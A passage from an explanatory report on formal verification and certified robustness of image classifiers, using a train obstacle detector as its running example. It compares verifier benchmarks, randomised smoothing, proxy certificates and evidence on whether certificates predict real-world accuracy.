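Several benchmarks draw new instances each year, so small changes between the two columns mean little. An instance also counts as settled when a verifier finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property. All 36 traffic-sign results in 2026 were counterexamples.

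Two other benchmarks resemble the railway's problem more closely. One uses a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, with a much smaller network in place of its main part. It requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep finding the same object when the pixels change slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 instances, but the benchmark's images contain 8,112 values, and the train's camera delivers about 740 times as many.

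The other covers camera movement, such as the vibration of a camera on a train. In 93 of 100 instances, the best verifiers proved that a classifier of indoor objects kept its answer. But the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance but only about three fifths of the vision transformer instances, even though VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers.

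The region is part of the explanation. The VGG16 instances range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. When only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most units keep the same sign throughout the region, so the verifier can treat them as linear. The number of units whose sign can change then matters far more than the total number of units. The transformer instances allow every input value to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range.

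The type of calculation also affects how hard a network is to verify. Transformers use attention, which calculates how much each part of the image should influence the others. Attention multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, and it applies softmax, a function that turns scores into shares. Neither operation is made of a few straight pieces, as a ReLU is, so a verifier needs looser bounds or many more splits.

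The benchmark's transformers were already simplified to make verification easier. They have only two or three layers, and a simpler alternative replaces one standard component. They correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary test images into ten classes, which is far too inaccurate for any safety-critical use.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the designers also removed every transformer instance that simple bounds could prove or a strong attack could refute. The success rate on randomly chosen images would be higher than three fifths. Even so, the contest provides no evidence that verifiers can handle transformers of ordinary size when every pixel can change.

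In 2026, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it, because its designers had removed the instances with known counterexamples. A faulty program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and on the photographs in 100 classes it proved only 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Its transformer results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

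### Training networks to be provable

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Between −1 and 1, the function from the hand-worked example is identical to

g(x) = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)).

The crudest method, using ranges alone, gives the exact maximum here. The two inner units can't output less than 0, so the outer unit can't output more than 0.5. Proving the same result for f took two kinds of bound and a split.

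Certified training steers a network towards forms like g. For each training image, the algorithm calculates bounds on the output over the whole perturbation set and adjusts the parameters to improve the worst case within those bounds. Interval bounds are the usual choice because they take little compute, but they overestimate how bad the worst case is, so training on them alone constrains the network too much. MTL-IBP, the method used to train the contest's hardest image classifiers, combines this overestimate with an underestimate based on the worst change that an attack can find.

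Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change in the perturbation set alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give current figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Largest change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
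|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 (0.8%) | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 (0.8%) | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 (3.1%) | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 (3.1%) | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

With certified training, about 35% of images withstand changes of 8/255, compared with none for the ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues attacked, but accuracy on unaltered images is about 37 percentage points lower. The networks also differ in design, so training may not account for the whole gap. A railway that allows 1 miss in 1,000 could not use a classifier that gets more than four in ten unaltered photographs wrong.

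For the smaller change of 2/255, the loss is only about 10 percentage points, but the results are harder to interpret because the verifier left some images undecided. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network but may be more robust. If all its undecided images are robust, its true robust accuracy is 74.6%, while the standard network's can be at most 72.6%. Across these four networks and two others, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts, which used 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

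### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample, which anyone can detect by running the network on that input. A proof covers every input in the region, so no single run can check it.

SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers report false proofs. It uses networks built to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. In 2025, every instance had a counterexample, so any reported proof was almost certainly an error. Out of 50 instances, NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and another verifier, CORA, for 18.

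The contest's main ranking nevertheless gave both verifiers points for those answers. Kaulen and colleagues explain that some counterexamples worked on the computer that found them but not on the one that checked them, because the two rounded numbers differently. They therefore published a second ranking, which accepted a counterexample if it missed the required output by no more than a millionth. On the photographs in 100 classes, NNV fell from first place in the main ranking, with 1,900 points for 190 reported proofs, to last in the second, with −1,140 points, because 19 of the proofs counted as wrong.

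A tolerance can lead a judge to reject a true claim. In the hand-worked example, f never exceeds 0.5, but a judge who accepts violations that fall short by a millionth would accept x = 0.5 as a counterexample. Under the compromise the organisers chose in 2026, a verifier can earn full points for a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001, but only one that works exactly can overturn another verifier's proof.

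Under these rules, α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and 1 wrong one, while PyRAT and Vibecheck gave no wrong answers. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, and a verifier called nnenum gave 58. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. An early-stage entry called Agate had 955, after a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

A verifier can also write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. In the example, suppose that f exceeds 0.6 somewhere between 0 and 1. On that interval, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs some y with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x − 0.5. Adding the two inequalities gives 2y ≥ x − 0.5, so f = x − 2y is at most 0.5, which contradicts the assumption. The verifier supplies the multiplier for each inequality, here 1 and 1, so the checker only has to do the arithmetic. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist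 whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker of this kind for proofs from the verifier Marabou. The contest's organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually. But the proof for a hard instance can be very large, because it has to cover every branch that the verifier explored.

Even a checked proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues exploited this assumption. A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up during the proof. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor.

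Another remedy is to verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* provides 912 programs for testing verifiers that work this way, ranging from single units to whole networks. Each is a complete C file with a property already known to hold or fail, so false proofs can be spotted immediately. For the train, the proof would have to cover the compiled detector on the processor it will run on, because rounding can differ between chips and software libraries.

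## Can random noise certify larger networks?

A verifier has to follow the calculations inside a network, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the network's size and complexity. Randomised smoothing avoids this because it uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If one answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees that small enough changes to the image cannot alter the result.

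Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to use the method to certify models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the strongest guarantee that the vote alone can support.

### The theorem

The guarantee covers every change up to a certain size, called the radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values (the ℓ2 norm). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a guarantee with a radius of 1 covers changing one value from black to white, or changing 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

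Cohen and colleagues distinguish the base classifier, which is the network itself, from the smoothed classifier, which returns the base classifier's most probable answer under noise. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Suppose the base classifier gives answer A on a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other answer with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every change smaller than

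R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. In practice, programs set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the train detector finds a cow in at least 99% of noisy copies with σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.16.

The proof finds the worst case among all base classifiers that label 99% of an image's noisy copies "obstacle". Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far that share can fall. It falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 2.33σ from the centre of the old cloud. For that classifier, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91%, a change of 1.0 lowers it to 63%, and a change of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier that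 starts at 99% keeps at least as large a share, so "obstacle" keeps its majority for changes up to 1.16. The real base classifier could be the one with the flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The theorem holds for networks of any size or design. But it certifies only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be as fragile as before. If a manufacturer certifies the smoothed classifier and then installs the original network on the train, the certificate doesn't apply to the installed network.

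### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and choose the most common answer.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies, count how often that answer comes up, and calculate a lower bound on its probability at 99.9% confidence. The copies have to be fresh for the same reason that a final test set does.
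3. If the lower bound is above one half, return the answer and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

If the detector finds the cow in 99,100 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound is 0.99 and the radius is 1.16. If it finds the cow in all of them, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ, which is 1.9 when σ = 0.5. That is the largest radius this test can certify, even for a detector that would never change its answer. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

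Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that speed, certifying the 5,000 photographs of the dummy on the test track would take more than six days. An engineer can do this before the train runs, but in service the train needs a majority vote for every image. With 100 copies, a vote took 0.15 seconds and the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause frequent abstentions by pushing images towards a tie, without breaking the certificate, so the railway would have to decide what the train does when the classifier abstains.

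*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more copies. The second claim is overstated. In the cow example, cutting the chance to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies shrinks the radius only from 1.16 to 1.15. The computation needed to run the network on so many copies is a more serious problem.

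### Removing the noise first

A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed an alternative called denoised smoothing, in which one network removes the noise from each copy and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The theorem still applies because the two networks together can serve as the base classifier.

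The early denoisers weren't good enough. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to remove noise of many strengths. They combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million and retrained neither. They ran the diffusion model for a single step because the usual many steps, though they make sharper pictures, add details that can change which object the picture shows.

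The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. The rows up to 2022 come from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | 6% (38%) | not reported |
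| Best networks trained for noise, to 2022 | 57% (68%) | 44.6% (57%) | 39.8% (49.8%) | 30.4% (49.8%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60%) |
| Single network, 2025 | 64% (≤77.4%) | 51.2% (≤77.4%) | 40% (≤77.4%) | 32.6% (≤77.4%) |

The last row is from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, by Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025). They trained one network to form similar internal representations of an image at different noise levels, so it needs no separate denoiser. They report only the best clean accuracy across noise levels, so the brackets show an upper limit. In their timings, their largest model processes 100,000 copies of an image in 1 minute 41 seconds, while the method of Carlini and colleagues takes 3 minutes 52 seconds for 10,000.

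Lei and colleagues report beating that method at every radius, but they re-ran it with a weaker classifier (81.35% accurate on clean images instead of 88.6%). The method's originally published results are better than theirs at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Lei and colleagues lead by two or three points at 1.5 and 2.0, but chance could explain a gap of that size, since they tested 500 images and Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a new best on ImageNet after training the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors, so the table may be out of date.

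Smoothing is no longer the only method that works at this scale. LipNeXt is a network whose output can change only slowly as its input changes, so a single run gives a deterministic certificate. A version with two billion parameters reaches 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Smoothing a much smaller ResNet-50 gives 56.1% at that radius and 60% accuracy on unaltered images, but takes 2,000 runs per image.

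### More noise, less accuracy

More noise permits a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Carlini and colleagues show the trade-off for one pair of networks:

| Noise σ | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

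The zeros come from the sampling limit. With the 10,000 copies used here, no certified radius can exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for the smallest noise level. The test could never certify an image at a radius of 1.0 with that much noise, so the first row doesn't show that every image is vulnerable at that radius.

The best noise level differs from image to image, but if it is chosen separately for each, a slightly altered image could get a different level from the original, and the theorem would no longer connect the two. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by smoothing the choice as well. One smoothed network picks the noise level and certifies that the choice is stable within some radius. A second classifies the image at that level, with its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two risks of error add up.

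The adaptive method is sound, and Sun and colleagues provide computer-checked proofs of their theorems, but its practical benefit on ImageNet is small. It certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5, with 74% accuracy on unaltered images. A fixed noise level of 0.5 does slightly better on all four measures. The adaptive method does better only at radius 2.0, where it certifies 17% of images and the fixed level certifies none, but a fixed noise level of 1.0 certifies 24% at that radius. The gains of 9% to 17% that Sun and colleagues report are relative to an earlier adaptive method.

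### Why the number of pixels matters

Most of the deterministic proofs limited the change to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm), for example to 8/255. If all d values change by ε, the total change, measured in the ℓ2 norm, is ε√d. A smoothing radius R therefore covers per-pixel changes only up to R/√d, the conversion given in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023).

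An ImageNet picture usually enters the network as 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the radius needed to cover the change is that amount times 388, the square root of the number of values. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of 0.0013 per value, about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Covering a change of 8/255 per value would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, that takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, over three times the whole range from black to white. The train's camera delivers six million values, so a radius of 1.16 covers a change of an eighth of a brightness step per value. Because the camera records only whole steps, the certificate covers no change that affects every value at once.

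Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable per-pixel change shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, the rate Gaussian noise already achieves. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that any noise that protects every possible base classifier against a fixed per-pixel change must grow with √d, until it obscures the image.

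There are two partial workarounds. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution version of the same image can tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the radius can both be four times as large. The certifiable change per pixel then stays the same instead of shrinking. However, averaging would blur the distant obstacles that the train has to find early.

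The other way is to use more information than the probability of the top answer. The impossibility result in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) applies only to methods that use this probability alone. The paper mentions a method that uses more information but runs 100 times slower. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) develops the theory of such methods, which can give larger radii.

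### Rotations and natural variation

Engineers can also add noise to a physical quantity instead of to pixels. To certify a detector against camera tilt, they would rotate each copy by a random angle. If the angles have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the lower bound is 0.99, the same formula gives a radius of 4.65 degrees. The dimension limit doesn't apply because the angle is a single number. However, rotating a digital image twice gives a slightly different image from rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation recalculates the pixels. A valid certificate has to account for that error.

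This requires someone to specify the change in advance. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) try to learn the relevant changes from data. For each image, they find the 500 most similar training images, measure the directions in which these differ, and add noise only in those directions. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions where similar images vary more.

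The task was to certify whether the person in each of 100 portraits was smiling. At a noise setting of 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified a correct answer for 45% of the images, no better than guessing, and the new method did so for 92%. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the same setting means a different amount of noise for each method. The ellipsoid also has no thickness outside the directions used to build it, so it doesn't cover a change that departs even slightly from them.

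A deeper problem is that Niazi and colleagues keep the shape of the noise fixed at the original image. In use, a detector would see only the altered image and work out the noise's shape from that image's neighbours, so their certificate doesn't cover that classifier. Sun and colleagues had to certify the choice of noise level for the same reason.

### Cheap certificates that are right for most inputs

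The remaining obstacle is cost. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose to replace the full certificate with a cheap test, a proxy, whose errors are rare on average. The proxy adds noise to one copy of the image and certifies the answer if the network's score for it exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold beforehand:

1. They collect a few hundred unlabelled images like those the network will meet in service.
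2. They run the full smoothing certificate on each. Only images that fail it can lead to a false approval.
3. They choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the failed images.

The limit on false approvals has to allow for attackers, who can alter an image to raise its score. If the tolerated rate of false approvals is 5%, the noise 0.5 and the radius 0.14, the smoothing theorem lowers the limit during calibration to 2.7%. With 500 images, the proxy may then approve at most 12 of those that failed. At a radius of 0.75, the limit falls to 0.08%, and 500 images are too few to show that any threshold meets it. Zargarbashi and colleagues list no result for the basic method at that radius.

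The smoothed ResNet-50 used to test the proxy on ImageNet is 60% accurate on unaltered images. At a radius of 0.14, the proxy reached 48.5% certified accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the full certificate. At a radius of 0.5, it reached 28%, compared with 47.6%. The proxy needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were used to choose the answer by vote.

The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. Ordinary smoothing has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for any given image. The proxy guarantees only that, on average over the whole stream of images, it approves an answer that an attacker has changed for at most 5% of them. An approval therefore guarantees nothing about the particular image. The 5% is also a share of all images, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong.

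The errors can also fall mostly on one group. If 3% of the train's images show obstacles in fog, the proxy could wrongly approve every one of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee holds however attackers alter each image within the radius, but not if they choose which images arrive, or if the weather or the route changes the mix. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate can be higher with an unlucky set. In one experiment, the measured rate was 5.8%.

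Engineers can run the full certificate on every image that the proxy rejects. This takes 829 runs per image and raises the share of certified images to 72%, slightly above the 70% for full smoothing. It doesn't restore the stronger guarantee, because engineers don't recheck the images that the proxy approves.

Other recent shortcuts need similar care. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its predictions on sample images, so its guarantee also holds on average. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, it reports 76.1% certified accuracy, compared with at most 10.2% for earlier methods using the same type of noise. Real networks are not linear, so these figures count as certified accuracy only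 if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend their proxy for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs to test with the full certificate. A tolerance of 5% is fifty times the railway's limit of 1 in 1,000. To lower the tolerance to 0.1% at a radius of 0.14, the railway would need at least 2,660 calibration images. With only that many, the proxy could not approve any calibration image that had failed the full certificate.

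## Does a robustness certificate show that a model will work in use?

A robustness certificate shows only that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to an image. A railway operator wants to know how often its obstacle detector will miss something on the line. The certificate helps with that only if the original answer was right, the certified changes resemble those that will occur in use, and the result extends to images that nobody has tested.

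### Stable answers can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates guarantee less security than users tend to assume. A wrong answer can be as stable as a right one, as with Detector C, which outputs "no obstacle" for every image. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same answer 75% of the time, whatever the image shows. The formula for randomised smoothing gives every image a certified radius of 0.67σ, or 0.34 when σ is 0.5, although the classifier has learned nothing.

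An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a cow by 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and the detector answers "no obstacle". The altered photograph may then get a certificate with a radius of 0.5, which correctly shows that no change smaller than 0.5 will restore the right answer. The radius can't exceed 1.5, because the original photograph is at that distance and gets a different answer. If a railway knows that attackers can only make changes smaller than 0.5, it can conclude from such a certificate that nobody has flipped the answer, but it can't conclude this without a known limit.

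Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers. Detector C has a certified accuracy of 50% on a test set in which half the images show obstacles, and 0% on the obstacles alone, so a useless classifier can't get a good score. But certified accuracy requires labelled images, and the images the train receives in service have no labels.

Suppose a model tested on 1,000 labelled images gives 700 correct answers with certificates, 30 wrong answers with certificates, and 270 answers without certificates. Its certified accuracy is 70%. If the images it is used on resemble the test images, about 4% of its certified answers will be wrong (30 of 730), and the certificates won't show which ones.

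Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other safeguards, leaving them with "more security theater than actual security". Their criticism concerns how people present certificates, and a railway can address much of it by asking for the ordinary miss rate alongside the certified accuracy.

### Small changes and natural ones

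Robustness certificates for images usually cover only tiny changes. On an ImageNet picture, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of about a third of a brightness step per value if the change is spread evenly. Darkening a mid-grey picture by 10% changes each value by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives an L2 distance of 19.4, or 39 times that radius.

A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a perturbation set large enough to include the view from a slightly moved camera also includes many images that no camera movement would produce. The verifier has to prove the answer for every image in the set, so the proof often fails.

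Certificates for tiny changes could still be useful evidence if networks that resist such changes were also more accurate under natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) looked for this link in 204 ImageNet networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Networks that do better on the ordinary test also tend to do better on new kinds of photograph, so a raw comparison would mostly measure general accuracy. To account for this, they used 78 standard networks to predict accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the ordinary test. A network's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the new photographs exceeds that prediction, in percentage points.

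On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set, effective robustness had almost no correlation (−0.05) with resistance to small deliberate changes.

Video was a partial exception. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the worst frame among about 20 neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered by an attack program, scored an average of 6.7 points higher than predicted on one video collection and 4.9 points higher on another. However, they were less accurate to begin with, and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were still less accurate on the worst frames than the standard version, by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

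Later results are similarly mixed. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 networks, including some of the same design trained with and without adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of both versions of one design, ConvNextS, and of an older network with about the same ordinary accuracy as the adversarially trained version.

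| Test images | ConvNextS, ordinary training | ConvNextS, adversarial training | ResNet-50, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 83.2% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| Unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.3% | 15.8% | 17.9% |
| Difficult viewpoints | 17.8% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Art and cartoons | 49.6% | 53.7% | 35.4% |
| Sketches | 37.1% | 39.4% | 23.0% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on art and sketches, probably because it makes networks rely more on shape, which drawings preserve. But it reduced accuracy on unusual settings and viewpoints to slightly below that of the older network, and viewpoints matter much more to a railway than drawings do.

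Resistance to attacks also weakens when the images themselves change. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 networks trained to resist small changes. They used ordinary test images and shifted images, which came from other sources or had added effects such as fog. When the attacks limited the change to each pixel, the share of images classified correctly under attack was on average 18 percentage points lower on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 27 points lower on shifted ImageNet images. Fog alone lowered the CIFAR-10 share by 30 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in their ranking fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. From the trend across networks, Li, Wang and colleagues predict that existing methods can't exceed about 43% on shifted ImageNet images.

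Most of this evidence concerns networks without certificates, but *CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of certified training methods, tested its networks on handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training data. Certified training helped greatly with some kinds, but it made networks worse at coping with changes in brightness, which a train encounters every day. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently do better on the corrupted digits.

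Certificates can also shrink in a new setting. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) tested a smoothed classifier of coloured digits, where the link between colour and digit changed between training and testing. Both accuracy and the average certified radius fell sharply on the test digits.

Training on more realistic changes seems to help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes networks that learn to imitate natural variation, such as bad weather, and then generate difficult training examples. In difficult natural conditions, classifiers trained this way were up to 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate than adversarially trained ones.

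### From tested images to new ones

A second photograph of the same cow, even one taken a moment later, will usually fall outside the region certified for the first. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls such a region an "extremely overfitted" specification. In the experiments for *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), the regions that a verifier could certify around reference images were too small to cover unseen test images.

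Sampling can extend the result to new images. Mu and Lim (2025) explain in *Get Global Guarantees* that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the probability that a model classifies a random input correctly and continues to do so under every change in the perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives 95% confidence that the model would correctly classify at least 68% of new photographs from the same source under every change within that radius, even after allowing for false certificates.

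For the train, if the detector found all 2,995 obstacles in a sample, each with a certificate, this would show that at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 would be missed or lack a certificate. That would be a stronger result than an ordinary test with no misses, because it would hold even if an attacker altered every image within the perturbation set. But current networks fall far short of this even on simple tasks. The best certified accuracy in *CTBENCH* for handwritten digits, when each pixel value could change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, was 98.52%, so about 15 digits in 1,000 were misclassified or uncertified.

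Combining several certified networks may not help much. Six networks in *CTBENCH* all failed to certify the same 93 of 10,000 digits. If their failures had been independent, there would probably have been no digit that all six failed to certify.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the share of unprotected inputs. An estimate within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million inputs.

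### Proofs about every input

Global robustness does not depend on a sample. It requires that any two inputs that differ by at most a given amount get the same answer. No useful classifier of continuous inputs can meet this requirement as stated, because two inputs on either side of the line between "obstacle" and "no obstacle" can be arbitrarily close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires agreement only when the network is confident about both inputs. A person or another system would have to handle the uncertain cases.

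The program TwoSafe follows two inputs through the network together and keeps a bound on the difference between them. This gives a tighter bound even for a single ReLU. Suppose two inputs between −1 and 1 differ by at most 0.01. Bounding each output separately shows only that both lie between 0 and 1, so they could differ by as much as 1. But a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the outputs actually differ by at most 0.01.

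The previous program for this kind of proof had handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs. The table gives some of TwoSafe's successful proofs.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Largest change per input | Minimum confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | 58 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | 1.9 hours |
| Activity recognition from body sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 11 seconds |
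| Activity recognition from body sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | 11 seconds |

The activity network's inputs run from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is half a percent of the range. For a change of that size, TwoSafe found a counterexample when the minimum confidence was 60%. The proof for ACAS Xu covers only one box of flight situations. Even Detector C would pass a test for global robustness.

For networks like LipNeXt, whose output can change only slowly as the input changes, a simple calculation can certify each new input in service. It checks that the best score is far enough ahead of the others. But Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier programs for this calculation could issue false certificates in ways an attacker could exploit. Some relied on power iteration, which estimates how much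 a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Power iteration can stop at too low a value, which makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved the code itself correct.

### When a certificate answers the practical question

Certificates are most useful when the perturbation set describes a real error with a known limit. Suppose a network uses a speed sensor accurate to within 0.5 km/h to decide whether to brake, and a certificate shows that its decision is the same for every speed within 0.5 km/h of the reading. The true speed, though unknown, is in that range, so the network would have made the same decision with a perfect sensor.

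Camera movement can be limited in the same way. If the mounting allows the camera to turn by at most half a degree, a certificate can cover every angle in that range. Durand and colleagues calculate such certificates in three steps:

1. For each pixel, work out which point of the original picture it would show at each angle, and so how its value changes as the camera turns.
2. Draw straight lines above and below this curve, using sample angles. Then use a limit on how fast the curve can change to move the lines far enough apart that the curve can't cross them between samples.
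3. Give these bounds to a verifier, which checks whether the network's answer can change.

The geometry works for any scene if the camera only turns. If the camera also moves sideways or forwards, the scene must be mostly flat, such as a runway or a traffic sign. Durand and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects whether a runway is visible and found that camera movement could change its output.

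Sometimes engineers know how often sensor errors of each size occur. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use these frequencies to calculate a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. Their program divides the possible inputs into regions and identifies those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe regions have a total probability of 99.8% and the unsafe ones 0.1%, the probability of a safe output is between 99.8% and 99.9%. Splitting the undecided regions into smaller ones narrows the range.

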